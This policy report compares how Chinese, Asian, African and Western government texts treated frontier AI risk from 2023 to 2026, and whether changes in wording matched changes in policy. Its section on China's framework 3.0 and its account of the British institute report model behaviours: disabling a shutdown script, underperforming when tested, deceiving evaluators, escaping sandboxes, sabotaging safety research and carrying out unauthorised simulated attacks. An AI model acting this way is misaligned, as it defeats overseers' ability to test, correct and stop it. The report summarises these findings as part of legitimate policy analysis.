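China signed the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations, neither of which mentions loss of control, but its own guidance on AI risks has given the subject more emphasis. Loss of control went from one sentence in the 2024 edition to a governing principle in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition also uses the word "catastrophic", which has not appeared in a main summit text since Bletchley.

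Among China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, only China has an earlier and a later document that clearly match. The verdicts mean the same as they do for the Western governments, but they all rest on particular passages rather than full counts. One reason is that the most important English distinction does not exist in Chinese.

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", and official translations use both. TC260, the standards committee that issues China's AI guidance under the country's internet regulator, has *anquan* in its full name, translated as "cybersecurity". The same word is translated as "safety" in the title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The full Chinese title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence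 Services* (2025), a national standard, contains the word twice, translated once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety".

The English translation of *anquan* can vary within a single sentence. The statement of principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) starts with a sentence that contains *anquan* five times. In the matching phrases, the official English translation of version 1.0 uses "security" twice, "safety" twice and "safe" once.

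A count of "safety" in an English edition therefore reflects the translator's habits as much as the government's concerns. Translation into Chinese can also obscure a change in wording. A translator would normally use *anquan* for both "safe" and "secure", so a Chinese version would not show the change from "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI" in New Delhi.

Counting *anquan* in the original gives a reliable total but doesn't separate "safety" from "security". Subtracting compounds helps a little, since *wangluo anquan* is always cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the 2026 release, contains the word eight times in three paragraphs. Two are in names that contain "cybersecurity", three are in the titles of the frameworks, and three are in ordinary text. A reader has to interpret those last three from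 context, and sometimes both meanings fit.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so the simplest rate is matches per 1,000 characters, which is comparable only with the rate for another Chinese text. The official file of version 3.0 contains the Chinese text followed by a full English one, so dividing English matches by the length of the whole file gives a rate that is too low.

The official English is still inconsistent in places. In the table of contents of version 3.0, two headings use the Chinese word *yansheng* for the same group of risks, but the English has "secondary" in one and "derivative" in the other. Press translations also differ from the official English. Version 2.0 refers to terrorists acquiring "relevant knowledge", but *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, has "relevant know-how". Neither difference affects the word list, but a similar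 one between "evaluation" and "assessment" would, because only "evaluation" is on it.

### China's framework as a document pair

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026, each time during China's national cybersecurity week. Version 2.0 keeps the overall structure of version 1.0, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. These two versions are therefore more closely matched than any of the Western pairs.

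Version 1.0, the earlier document, came out slightly after the window used for other countries, which ends in mid-2024. But it was published between the Seoul summit and the Paris summit, where the summit texts stopped naming specific dangers, so the two documents still cover the period of the main decline.

The framework is not a national strategy, however. Officials call version 2.0 a "technical document" in the regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the framework to the US standards agency's voluntary risk management framework, but add that China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes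 version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", while Xinhua names the committee. Both attributions are reasonable because the regulator supervised the work. Still, a standards committee's list of risks shouldn't be compared with a White House plan for economic growth.

Whether the framework reflects Chinese thinking also depends on its audience. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 publishes an official English version and refers to a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which could suggest a foreign audience. They conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use, partly because version 1.0 quickly led to Chinese technical standards and TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event a week before the UN General Assembly.

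### What the three versions contain

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | The same weapons, with an account of how terrorists could get the knowledge from a model | A call for shared rules on "catastrophic risks" |
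| Loss of control | One sentence, as a future ethical risk | A governing principle, and a warning about sudden leaps in intelligence | A governing principle, reported cases and a warning about recursive self-improvement |
| Safety testing | Regular tests by developers, and an assessment system based on risk levels | An "AI safety assessment system" and a scheme for grading risks | Concern that models deceive their evaluators |

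The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), needs as much care as *anquan*. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary separates two meanings. In one, a machine stops working as its rules or operators intend. In the other, people lose the ability to steer and manage it. TC260 has used both, and a third as well:

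| Version | What gets out of control | How the passage counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | AI systems in areas such as finance, energy and traffic, after misuse or an attack | Malfunction, so no match |
| 2.0 | Knowledge of how to make weapons | Catastrophic risk |
| 3.0 | A single machine in a group of robots or drones | Malfunction, so no match |
| 3.0 | The behaviour of an AI agent | Loss of control |

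A search of version 1.0 for "loss of control" finds one result, a false match. The relevant sentence is under the title "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", where version 1.0 warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The word list catches this sentence through the term "self-replication".

That sentence described the last of 26 risks in version 1.0. The table that matches risks to countermeasures lists only one measure for it, emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors such as government and infrastructure. These controls would not cover a power-seeking model outside those sectors.

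In Jiang's translation, Version 2.0 repeats the same behaviours almost item by item and adds that they might follow sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. The larger change is that TC260 added preventing loss of control to its governing principles and wrote in a new appendix that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". According to Sheehan and Singer, the proposed measures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The verdict is "rose" because loss of control moved from the end of a list to the principles and gained its own remedies.

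Language on weapons increased less between versions 1.0 and 2.0 than some accounts suggest. Version 1.0 already covered AI-developed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrolled AI, although Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, credits version 2.0 with bringing both into policy considerations. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, described version 1.0 at the time as giving "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. The instruction to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets, which Sheehan and Singer cite from version 2.0, is also in version 1.0 in nearly the same words.

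In 2025, TC260 added an explanation of how extremists could use models to learn how to make weapons. Models train on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some can also retrieve documents while answering a question. Extremists could learn from either source. This addition supports a provisional rating of "rose", though a full count could reduce it to "held".

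Both versions include safety testing. Sheehan and Singer single out the 2025 call for a safety assessment system, but version 1.0 already included a call for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Its instructions for developers also included running regular safety tests in simulated environments and writing detailed reports. Most of these tests are general, covering "all kinds of application scenarios", and the instructions don't specifically mention dangerous capabilities.

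Errors in secondary accounts can distort such comparisons. Geopolitechs lists three types of risk in version 1.0, including indirect effects such as the electricity demand of data centres, but version 1.0 has only two types and does not mention electricity. Jiang correctly describes the third type as new in 2025, a change that a researcher relying on the Geopolitechs summary would have missed.

#### The 2026 version

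In version 3.0, TC260 treats loss of control partly as something that has begun to happen. One entry on model safety describes models that gain system access without permission, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, that deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being tested, and that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

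None of the summit texts is as specific. At Seoul, ministers mentioned a potential capability to evade oversight, whereas TC260 describes reported incidents. In the preface, TC260 also describes a self-accelerating trend in which AI recursively improves itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of this trend could exceed what people can foresee and manage. The word list catches this passage only because it includes an entry for recursive self-improvement, which Burnham's remarks made necessary.

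One of the principles is to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Burnham proposed nearly the same principle to a parliamentary committee 11 weeks later, though British officials probably did not take it from a Chinese standards document. Version 1.0 also included the idea, but only as advice that users in key sectors should make sure AI products "remain subject to human control".

TC260 says in a short clause that it will actively study shared rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, but it does not define the term or give an example in that sentence. TC260 added the clause after version 1.0 and changed little else in the statement of principles.

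Some of the rise comes from the type of document, because each new edition of a risk list tends to keep the old entries and add more. The list had 26 entries in 2024 and nearly 30 in 2025. The English text also grew from 27 pages in version 1.0 to about 80 in version 3.0, which would increase almost any raw count. Moving a subject into the governing principles is better evidence than additional mentions, since it doesn't follow from length.

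### Other Chinese documents

China's five-year plan and its July 2025 global action plan on AI governance are better known, but neither can be used in this pair. The five-year plan sets goals for the whole economy, so it would be unsurprising if it didn't mention loss of control. The action plan proposes cooperation to other governments, so a warning in it could be there for diplomatic reasons. Each would need to be compared with an earlier document of the same kind.

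Official texts on narrower subjects are less consistent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that China's white paper on arms control mentioned the risk of AI being combined with dual-use chemicals, but did not address biological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. The same issue describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts loss of control as a risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely soon. By September 2026, the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

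Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice". Control over political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. The framework is therefore good evidence that frontier risk became more prominent in China's safety guidance, but much weaker evidence of how highly the government prioritizes it.

### India

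A rise in risk language between India's 2018 national strategy and its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 would show little about the government's concerns. The 2018 strategy predates ChatGPT and is a plan for using AI in areas such as health care and farming, and a document about governance will almost always contain more about risk than one about economic uses. India had no strategy from the months around Bletchley to use instead.

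Comparing texts of nearly the same date is more useful. The guidelines have "governance" in their title, but the word does not appear in the New Delhi declaration three months later. This difference, like the electronics minister's foreword to the scientific report, is a reason not to treat the declaration as a statement of India's own views, though neither shows whether frontier-risk language rose or fell in India.

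### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan adopted its AI basic plan in December 2025 under a law passed that year. The previous national strategy dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, so comparing the two is biased toward showing a rise in frontier-risk language, as it is for Canada. Japan also issued AI guidelines in April 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but they are advice to businesses rather than a national strategy.

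South Korea's strategy of September 2024 is as late as China's first framework, and a researcher could accept it on the same terms. The later document is harder to compare because it is an action plan, which assigns tasks to ministries. A passage about what a dangerous model might do could disappear simply because it isn't a task. South Korea also has an AI law, in force since January 2026, with safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. As in the European Union, coverage of frontier risk may have moved from strategies into law.

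The original terms for safety and security are easier to count in Korean and Japanese than in Chinese, but a search can still miscount them. Korean usually distinguishes *anjeon* (safety) from *boan* (security against attack). Japanese uses *anzen* for safety and often borrows the English word "security" for computers, but its usual term for national security is *anzen hoshō*, so a search for *anzen* would count some passages on defence as passages on safety.

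Singapore has the best early document of the three, a national strategy written in English and published in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The later document in the pair would have to be a successor to that strategy, so official guidance for companies on generative AI or AI agents does not qualify.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is not a suitable substitute for a national document, although it has Singapore in its title and appears on the website of the country's AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a scientific meeting in May 2026. The steering committee includes an official from a Singaporean government agency, but most of its members are researchers from other countries, including the United States, Canada and China, and all contributors took part in their individual capacities. Attributing the document to Singapore would repeat the mistake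 of attributing the Bletchley Chair's Summary to 28 governments.

### African strategies

African governments write far more about development than about the dangers of advanced AI. The main evidence is *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, a July 2026 study of AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, together with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten states and the Union. The researchers coded every document by hand because they judged the collection too small and too varied for topic modelling or automatic classification.

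For the strategies they recorded tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail. All 13 countries score "high" on development. The safety scores vary widely:

| Attention to safety | National and regional strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
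| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Nine countries appear in both columns. Four score lower in speeches than in strategies, one scores higher and four score the same. Ethiopia scores medium-high in strategies but low in speeches. To a researcher comparing a strategy from 2023 with a speech from 2026, that difference would look like a retreat, although it comes from the type of document.

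A strategy can score high on safety without discussing frontier risk, because the study's scores combine "proximate" concerns, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, with "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Nigeria scores high and has a formal scheme for assessing and categorising risks, while Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism, lost jobs and the power of platforms, but none of these is frontier-risk language.

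The researchers found that where strategies and speeches do raise safety, they concentrate overwhelmingly on proximate concerns. The researchers are less clear about how much attention structural concerns get, including risks from increasingly capable frontier systems. They write in their results that these concerns "receive little attention", but in their conclusion that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all". The difference matters for measuring a retreat, because a government can drop language on loss of control only if it previously wrote some.

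Biological weapons have features of both categories. Making one with a model's help is misuse of an existing system, like cybercrime, but the harm could be catastrophic. The study therefore doesn't show whether any African strategy mentions them. It also reports no measure of coder agreement, and some of its judgements are hard to reconcile. The text places South Africa among the countries that emphasise governance more, but South Africa's strategy scores below those of Ghana and Rwanda, which the text calls intermediate.

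The 13 strategies are not fully independent evidence either. Faveri and Bhasin compared national strategies with those of their regions and found the closest alignment between the African Union and its members. If members adopted the Union's priorities, many national strategies could omit a subject because the continental strategy did. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* also notes that most African states have no strategy, so its sample contains the governments most engaged with AI.

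Summit signatures add little information about these national texts. The endorsement list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, includes six of the 13 countries. Morocco has a high safety score, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda have medium-high scores, and Egypt and Senegal have low scores.

### Governments with nothing to drop

Kenya and Rwanda accepted other governments' wording on chemical weapons and models that evade oversight when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and they later signed the New Delhi declaration, which names no danger. According to the African study, their own strategies never gave those dangers much space, although the summit texts alone suggest that both countries went from detailed warnings to none.

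A text without frontier-risk language can stay the same or gain some, but it can't lose any. Such governments therefore have to be left out when measuring how common retreat is:

share that retreated = governments that dropped the subject ÷ governments that had it earlier

Suppose that three of ten governments wrote about loss of control in 2023 and that one of the three had stopped by 2026. The share that retreated is one in three. It would also be accurate to report that 90 per cent of all ten governments did not retreat, which sounds reassuring, or that 80 per cent of the latest strategies do not mention loss of control, which sounds like a collapse. Both figures mostly reflect the seven governments that never raised the subject. If none of the ten had raised it, the share that retreated would be undefined.

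A finding of "never present" also needs evidence from two documents, both read in full. Many African countries have published only one strategy, so even "never present" would be too strong a claim for them at the moment.

### Verdicts

| Government | Documents compared | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | Safety testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Safety framework 1.0 of 2024; version 2.0 of 2025 | Probably rose | Rose | Held, mostly as general testing | Passages; guidance, not a strategy |
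| China | Safety framework 1.0 of 2024; version 3.0 of 2026 | Rose | Rose | Probably held | Passages, partly in Chinese |
| India | Strategy of 2018; governance guidelines of 2025 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Different kinds of document |
| Japan | Strategy of 2022; basic plan of 2025 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Earlier document predates ChatGPT |
| South Korea | Strategy of 2024; latest action plan | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Different kinds of document |
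| Singapore | Strategy of 2023; later guidance | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Different kinds of document |
| 13 African countries | One strategy or framework each | No verdict | No verdict; little or no mention | No verdict | One date; hand coding by *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* |

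## Whether changes in wording match changes in policy

Wording was a poor guide to policy in two cases. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul wrote in detail about severe risks and planned to propose shared limits on them, but no joint proposal seems to have followed. In February 2025, Britain removed the word "safety" from its AI institute's name, but the institute then published more about dangerous models than it had before.

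Policy therefore has to be measured separately from wording. The most useful measures are laws in force, the budgets and staff of the bodies that test models, the number of models those bodies test, and the evaluations they publish. The next table sorts the documented cases by wording and action.

| | Action continued or began | Action stopped, shrank or never came |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk wording kept | EU duties on the most capable models; South Korea's AI Basic Act | The Seoul plan for risk thresholds |
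| Frontier-risk wording dropped or weakened | Britain's renamed institute; model testing by the renamed US institute; the international scientific report | Publications by the US institute; what summits ask of AI companies |

These are the cases with enough public evidence to classify, so the number in each cell doesn't show how common each combination is. The US institute appears twice because it kept testing models after it stopped publishing the results.

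### The Seoul thresholds plan

A threshold is a predefined point above which a developer has to take extra precautions. In the closing part of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as reproduced by the Australian government, ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They promised only to try to write proposals, not to set thresholds or reach an agreement.

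The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, went further than the statement itself, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Anyone who measured the outcome against that promise would judge it more harshly than the statement justifies.

The follow-up was mostly research. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts and a public consultation from autumn 2024, carried out partly by the OECD. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 responded to up to 98 statements each. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that the computing power used to train a model is too crude a measure to determine by itself whether a risk is unacceptable.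 They disagreed about how many thresholds there should be and how to justify them. Most wanted companies to disclose a breach, but they disagreed on what else a company should do about one.

The survey began in mid-September 2024, almost four months after the Seoul summit and less than five months before the Paris summit. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, Schuett and colleagues still thought it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

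The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* announced an expert panel for 7 February 2025, three days before the main Paris sessions, and cited the Seoul ambition. Britain's institute co-organised the panel. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants compared AI with aviation, where the American regulator accepts no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Developers of new and constantly changing models have too little accident data to support such a figure, although some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. The account ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

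The adopted Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concludes that the summit ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". This slightly overstates the case, because one Seoul signatory's institute helped run a panel on thresholds, though the panel did not amount to a proposal from the 27 countries.

The ministers had set the same deadline for the final version of the scientific report on AI safety, and it appeared on time. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes the report as newly released at the summit, although the organisers moved discussion of it to a back room. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and AISI, the British institute, coordinated the work, but the statement did not assign the thresholds plan to any particular body.

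This difference probably explains more than the strength of the language does. The summits still have no permanent staff to follow up on promises. In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues renewed their call for a durable secretariat and separate technical meetings. The thresholds were also harder to produce than the report, because the report could describe disagreements without settling them. The failure is therefore weak evidence that ministers were insincere.

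Companies did more than governments. The OECD account lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that published the safety frameworks promised at Seoul, including thresholds, most of which concern weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Outsiders had to check the companies' compliance. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the summit programme included no follow-up with the companies, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that a civil-society tracker of their commitments came out after the deadline.

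### The renamed institutes

Britain announced its institute's new name on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither subject is part of frontier risk, so this narrowing doesn't support the claim of a retreat from it, and may even have left more staff to work on dangerous capabilities.

AISI's blog lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the institute was renamed, about two a month, and 72 from then until 26 October 2026, about 3.5 a month. "Safety" appears in six of the 25 earlier titles (24 per cent) and four of the 72 later ones (6 per cent). One of those four uses the word only in the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute. A researcher who counted words in these titles would report a steep retreat, although the institute was publishing more often than before.

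In May 2024 the institute reported tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of the safeguards against misuse. It continued to study all of these after it was renamed, and did more work on loss of control. Researchers built one benchmark for models that copy themselves and another for agents that break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which evaluators run them. They also tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In September 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

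Blog posts are an imperfect measure of testing, because they also cover partnerships and software tools. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), gives a better figure of more than 30 advanced models tested by December 2025. That total covers the institute's work under both its names, so it can't show whether the pace of testing changed. Part of the increase in posts may reflect greater openness. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, the institute had until then shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

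The American case begins the same way. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the American institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", but ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI would have similar responsibilities, including evaluating models for national security risks.

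The centre continued testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The announcement also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with agreements.

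Outsiders could then no longer see the results. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* relays a Reuters report that the department had removed the May announcement from its website. On 26 June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings. In August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department for the reasons. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

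| Measure | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Change of name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025; CAISSI by October 2026 |
| Tests, both periods combined | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publication after the first renaming | Increased | Continued at first, stopped by mid-2026 |
| Annual budget in late 2026 | About eight times the American figure | $10 million |
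| Permanent head in November 2026 | Not compared | None |

The two test totals count different things, because evaluators can run several evaluations on one model. The budgets are easier to interpret. The centre gets $10 million a year to examine models from the country with most of the leading developers.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The AP reports that officials fired the first within days of hiring him and that the second resigned after a few months, but Khanna cites public reports that the White House ousted both. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information, a news site, that three senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Kratsios had dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi eight months earlier. Supporters of the move told the AP that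 it could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding, while critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings.

The American centre continued some testing after June. In July, AISI listed a joint assessment with the centre on the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Khanna's letter quotes the finding that the model's guardrails do not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Outsiders can't tell whether testing in most of the centre's other work has grown or shrunk since then.

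Secrecy also affects the testing procedure that Trump ordered in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The June order is good evidence that a testing policy exists, but researchers can't use it to measure how well the policy works.

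Two other projects continued after the summit texts stopped mentioning them. Bengio and colleagues published a new edition of the scientific report in 2026. Drafters cut the network of safety institutes from the Paris text, and the network later dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met again in Seoul in July 2026.

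### Duties in European and South Korean law

The European Union signed the Paris and New Delhi declarations while its own law on frontier models, the AI Act, was taking effect. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than six months after the Paris summit. The European Commission gained the power to fine those developers on 2 August 2026, less than six months after the New Delhi summit. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

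Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or attack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, a month before South Korea endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 calculations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to incidents.

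The Korean threshold is ten times the European one, so it covers fewer models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would be negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. The Korean government said it would wait at least a year before fining anyone. Both laws belong in the "wording kept, action kept" cell, but the European duties are much stronger.

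A duty can also be in force without regulators enforcing it. Better measures for the coming years would be the number of models the European Commission examines, the documents it demands and the changes companies make as a result.

### The New Delhi company commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover different subjects from the safety promises that companies made at Seoul, although they look like a successor to them. According to Global Government Forum, participating companies commit to gathering evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity. They also commit to developing datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages and cultures.

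Neither commitment concerns weapons or loss of control, but a careless search would record both as safety testing because their titles contain "Frontier AI" and "Evaluations". The second commitment, as described, aims to make AI work well for more people, though it could also help develop the testing methods ministers asked for at Seoul, which take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

The companies' earlier promises still applied after they made the new ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes company frameworks that call for a pause in deployment or stronger security when a model reaches a certain capability. The New Delhi summit demanded less of companies, but this does not show whether they test less carefully.

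DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance* (2026) criticises the New Delhi Declaration for lacking specific commitments on enforceable safety standards. It also notes that earlier summits aimed instead for practical results, such as Britain's institute. If summits are judged by their practical results, the better criticism of New Delhi is that its results had little to do with frontier risk.

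### How much weight wording deserves

A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and the wording is partly the result of bargaining. Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI cites a report in The Times that the United States insisted that the Paris statement omit existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The adopted statement covers both the environmental impact and the United Nations, and the United States did not sign it. If the report is right, existential risk may have been left out only because that was the easiest of the three demands to grant.

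Wording also depends on the audience. Lutnick's promise to free innovators from standards was meant for industry, but the centre's list of duties hardly changed. Peter Kyle, the British technology minister, introduced a plan about AI's opportunities in January 2025, but the same commentary quotes him as warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Neither the plan nor the warning alone would fairly describe what the British government was doing.

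Yet officials do act on texts, and researchers use them too. When a government leaves a danger out of a text, both groups have nothing to cite on it later. NIST explains that the centre renegotiated its testing agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, so the wording of a strategy changed the terms on which companies hand over their models. The Seoul ministers' thresholds plan had no such effect on their own governments, but researchers have used it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a reason for proposing thresholds, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats it as the start of efforts to define intolerable AI risks.

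A summit's agenda matters too. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participants who wanted to present new security threats or company safety frameworks during the Paris summit had to organise events in hotels around the city. Officials who came only for the main programme could easily have missed these events.

The strongest reason for caution about the reassuring cases is that policy may change later than wording. The EU adopted its AI Act and South Korea passed its law in 2024, when concern about frontier risk was high, and Britain founded its institute in 2023. Their continued operation in 2026 may reflect decisions made before the wording changed. If governments have lost interest, the effect may first appear in later budgets, amendments to these laws or a lack of new bills, and three years of evidence can't rule this out.

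### What research on promises adds

Political scientists have studied for decades whether parties keep their election promises, and have found that parties keep more of them than most voters expect. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone generally kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. An earlier review by Pétry and Collette (2009) found that parties kept an average of 67 per cent of their pledges across studies in North America and Europe.

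Figures on how often winning parties keep their election pledges shouldn't be applied to summit texts. Researchers count a pledge only if it is specific enough to test, which would exclude most summit sentences, in which governments "recognise" or "stress" something. A winning party also usually controls the ministries that must carry out its pledges, and voters can punish it for breaking them. A summit declaration divides responsibility among dozens of governments, so if sharing power makes promises harder to keep, the share of summit pledges kept should be much lower.

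Pledge studies also start from promises that parties made, whereas the retreat claim depends on inferring a missing policy from a missing promise. A high rate of kept promises is no evidence for that inference, because governments do many things they never announced in a manifesto.

Research on non-binding international agreements is more relevant. In a 1987 declaration, countries around the North Sea agreed to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen they released into vulnerable waters by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most met the phosphorus target but missed the target for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms and is harder to control. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, argue that non-binding declarations can help governments agree on ambitious goals sooner, while binding rules are more useful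 for carrying them out.

The North Sea countries had a baseline year, a percentage target and later conferences at which ministers reviewed progress. The Seoul ministers had only a deadline, and they had no agreed unit comparable to tonnes for measuring the risk from a model.

Making an agreement binding does not solve the problem either. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that the main exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only treaty design feature that seemed likely to improve results. The study covers agreements between states, so it applies only loosely to domestic laws, but it is a reason to look at the size of South Korea's fine as well as the date its law took effect.

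### Rules for inferring policy from text

1. Look for a task, a responsible body and a date. A sentence with all three can be checked later, and it predicts action better than a strong adjective does. The scientific report had all three by the time of the Seoul summit, while the thresholds plan had no responsible body.

2. Take a promise from the adopted text. Press releases and speeches often make it sound firmer, as the British account of the Seoul plan did.

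3. Treat a new name as a change in wording only. Then compare the body's budget, staff, tests and publications before and after. If the published totals combine both periods, as they do for the British and American institutes, leave the direction of change open.

4. Record testing and publication separately. When a government stops publishing, the entry for later tests is "unknown". Recording it as zero would turn secrecy into evidence that testing stopped, and assuming the old pace would be just as wrong.

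5. Give domestic law more weight than a joint declaration, then check the penalties and whether anyone enforces them.

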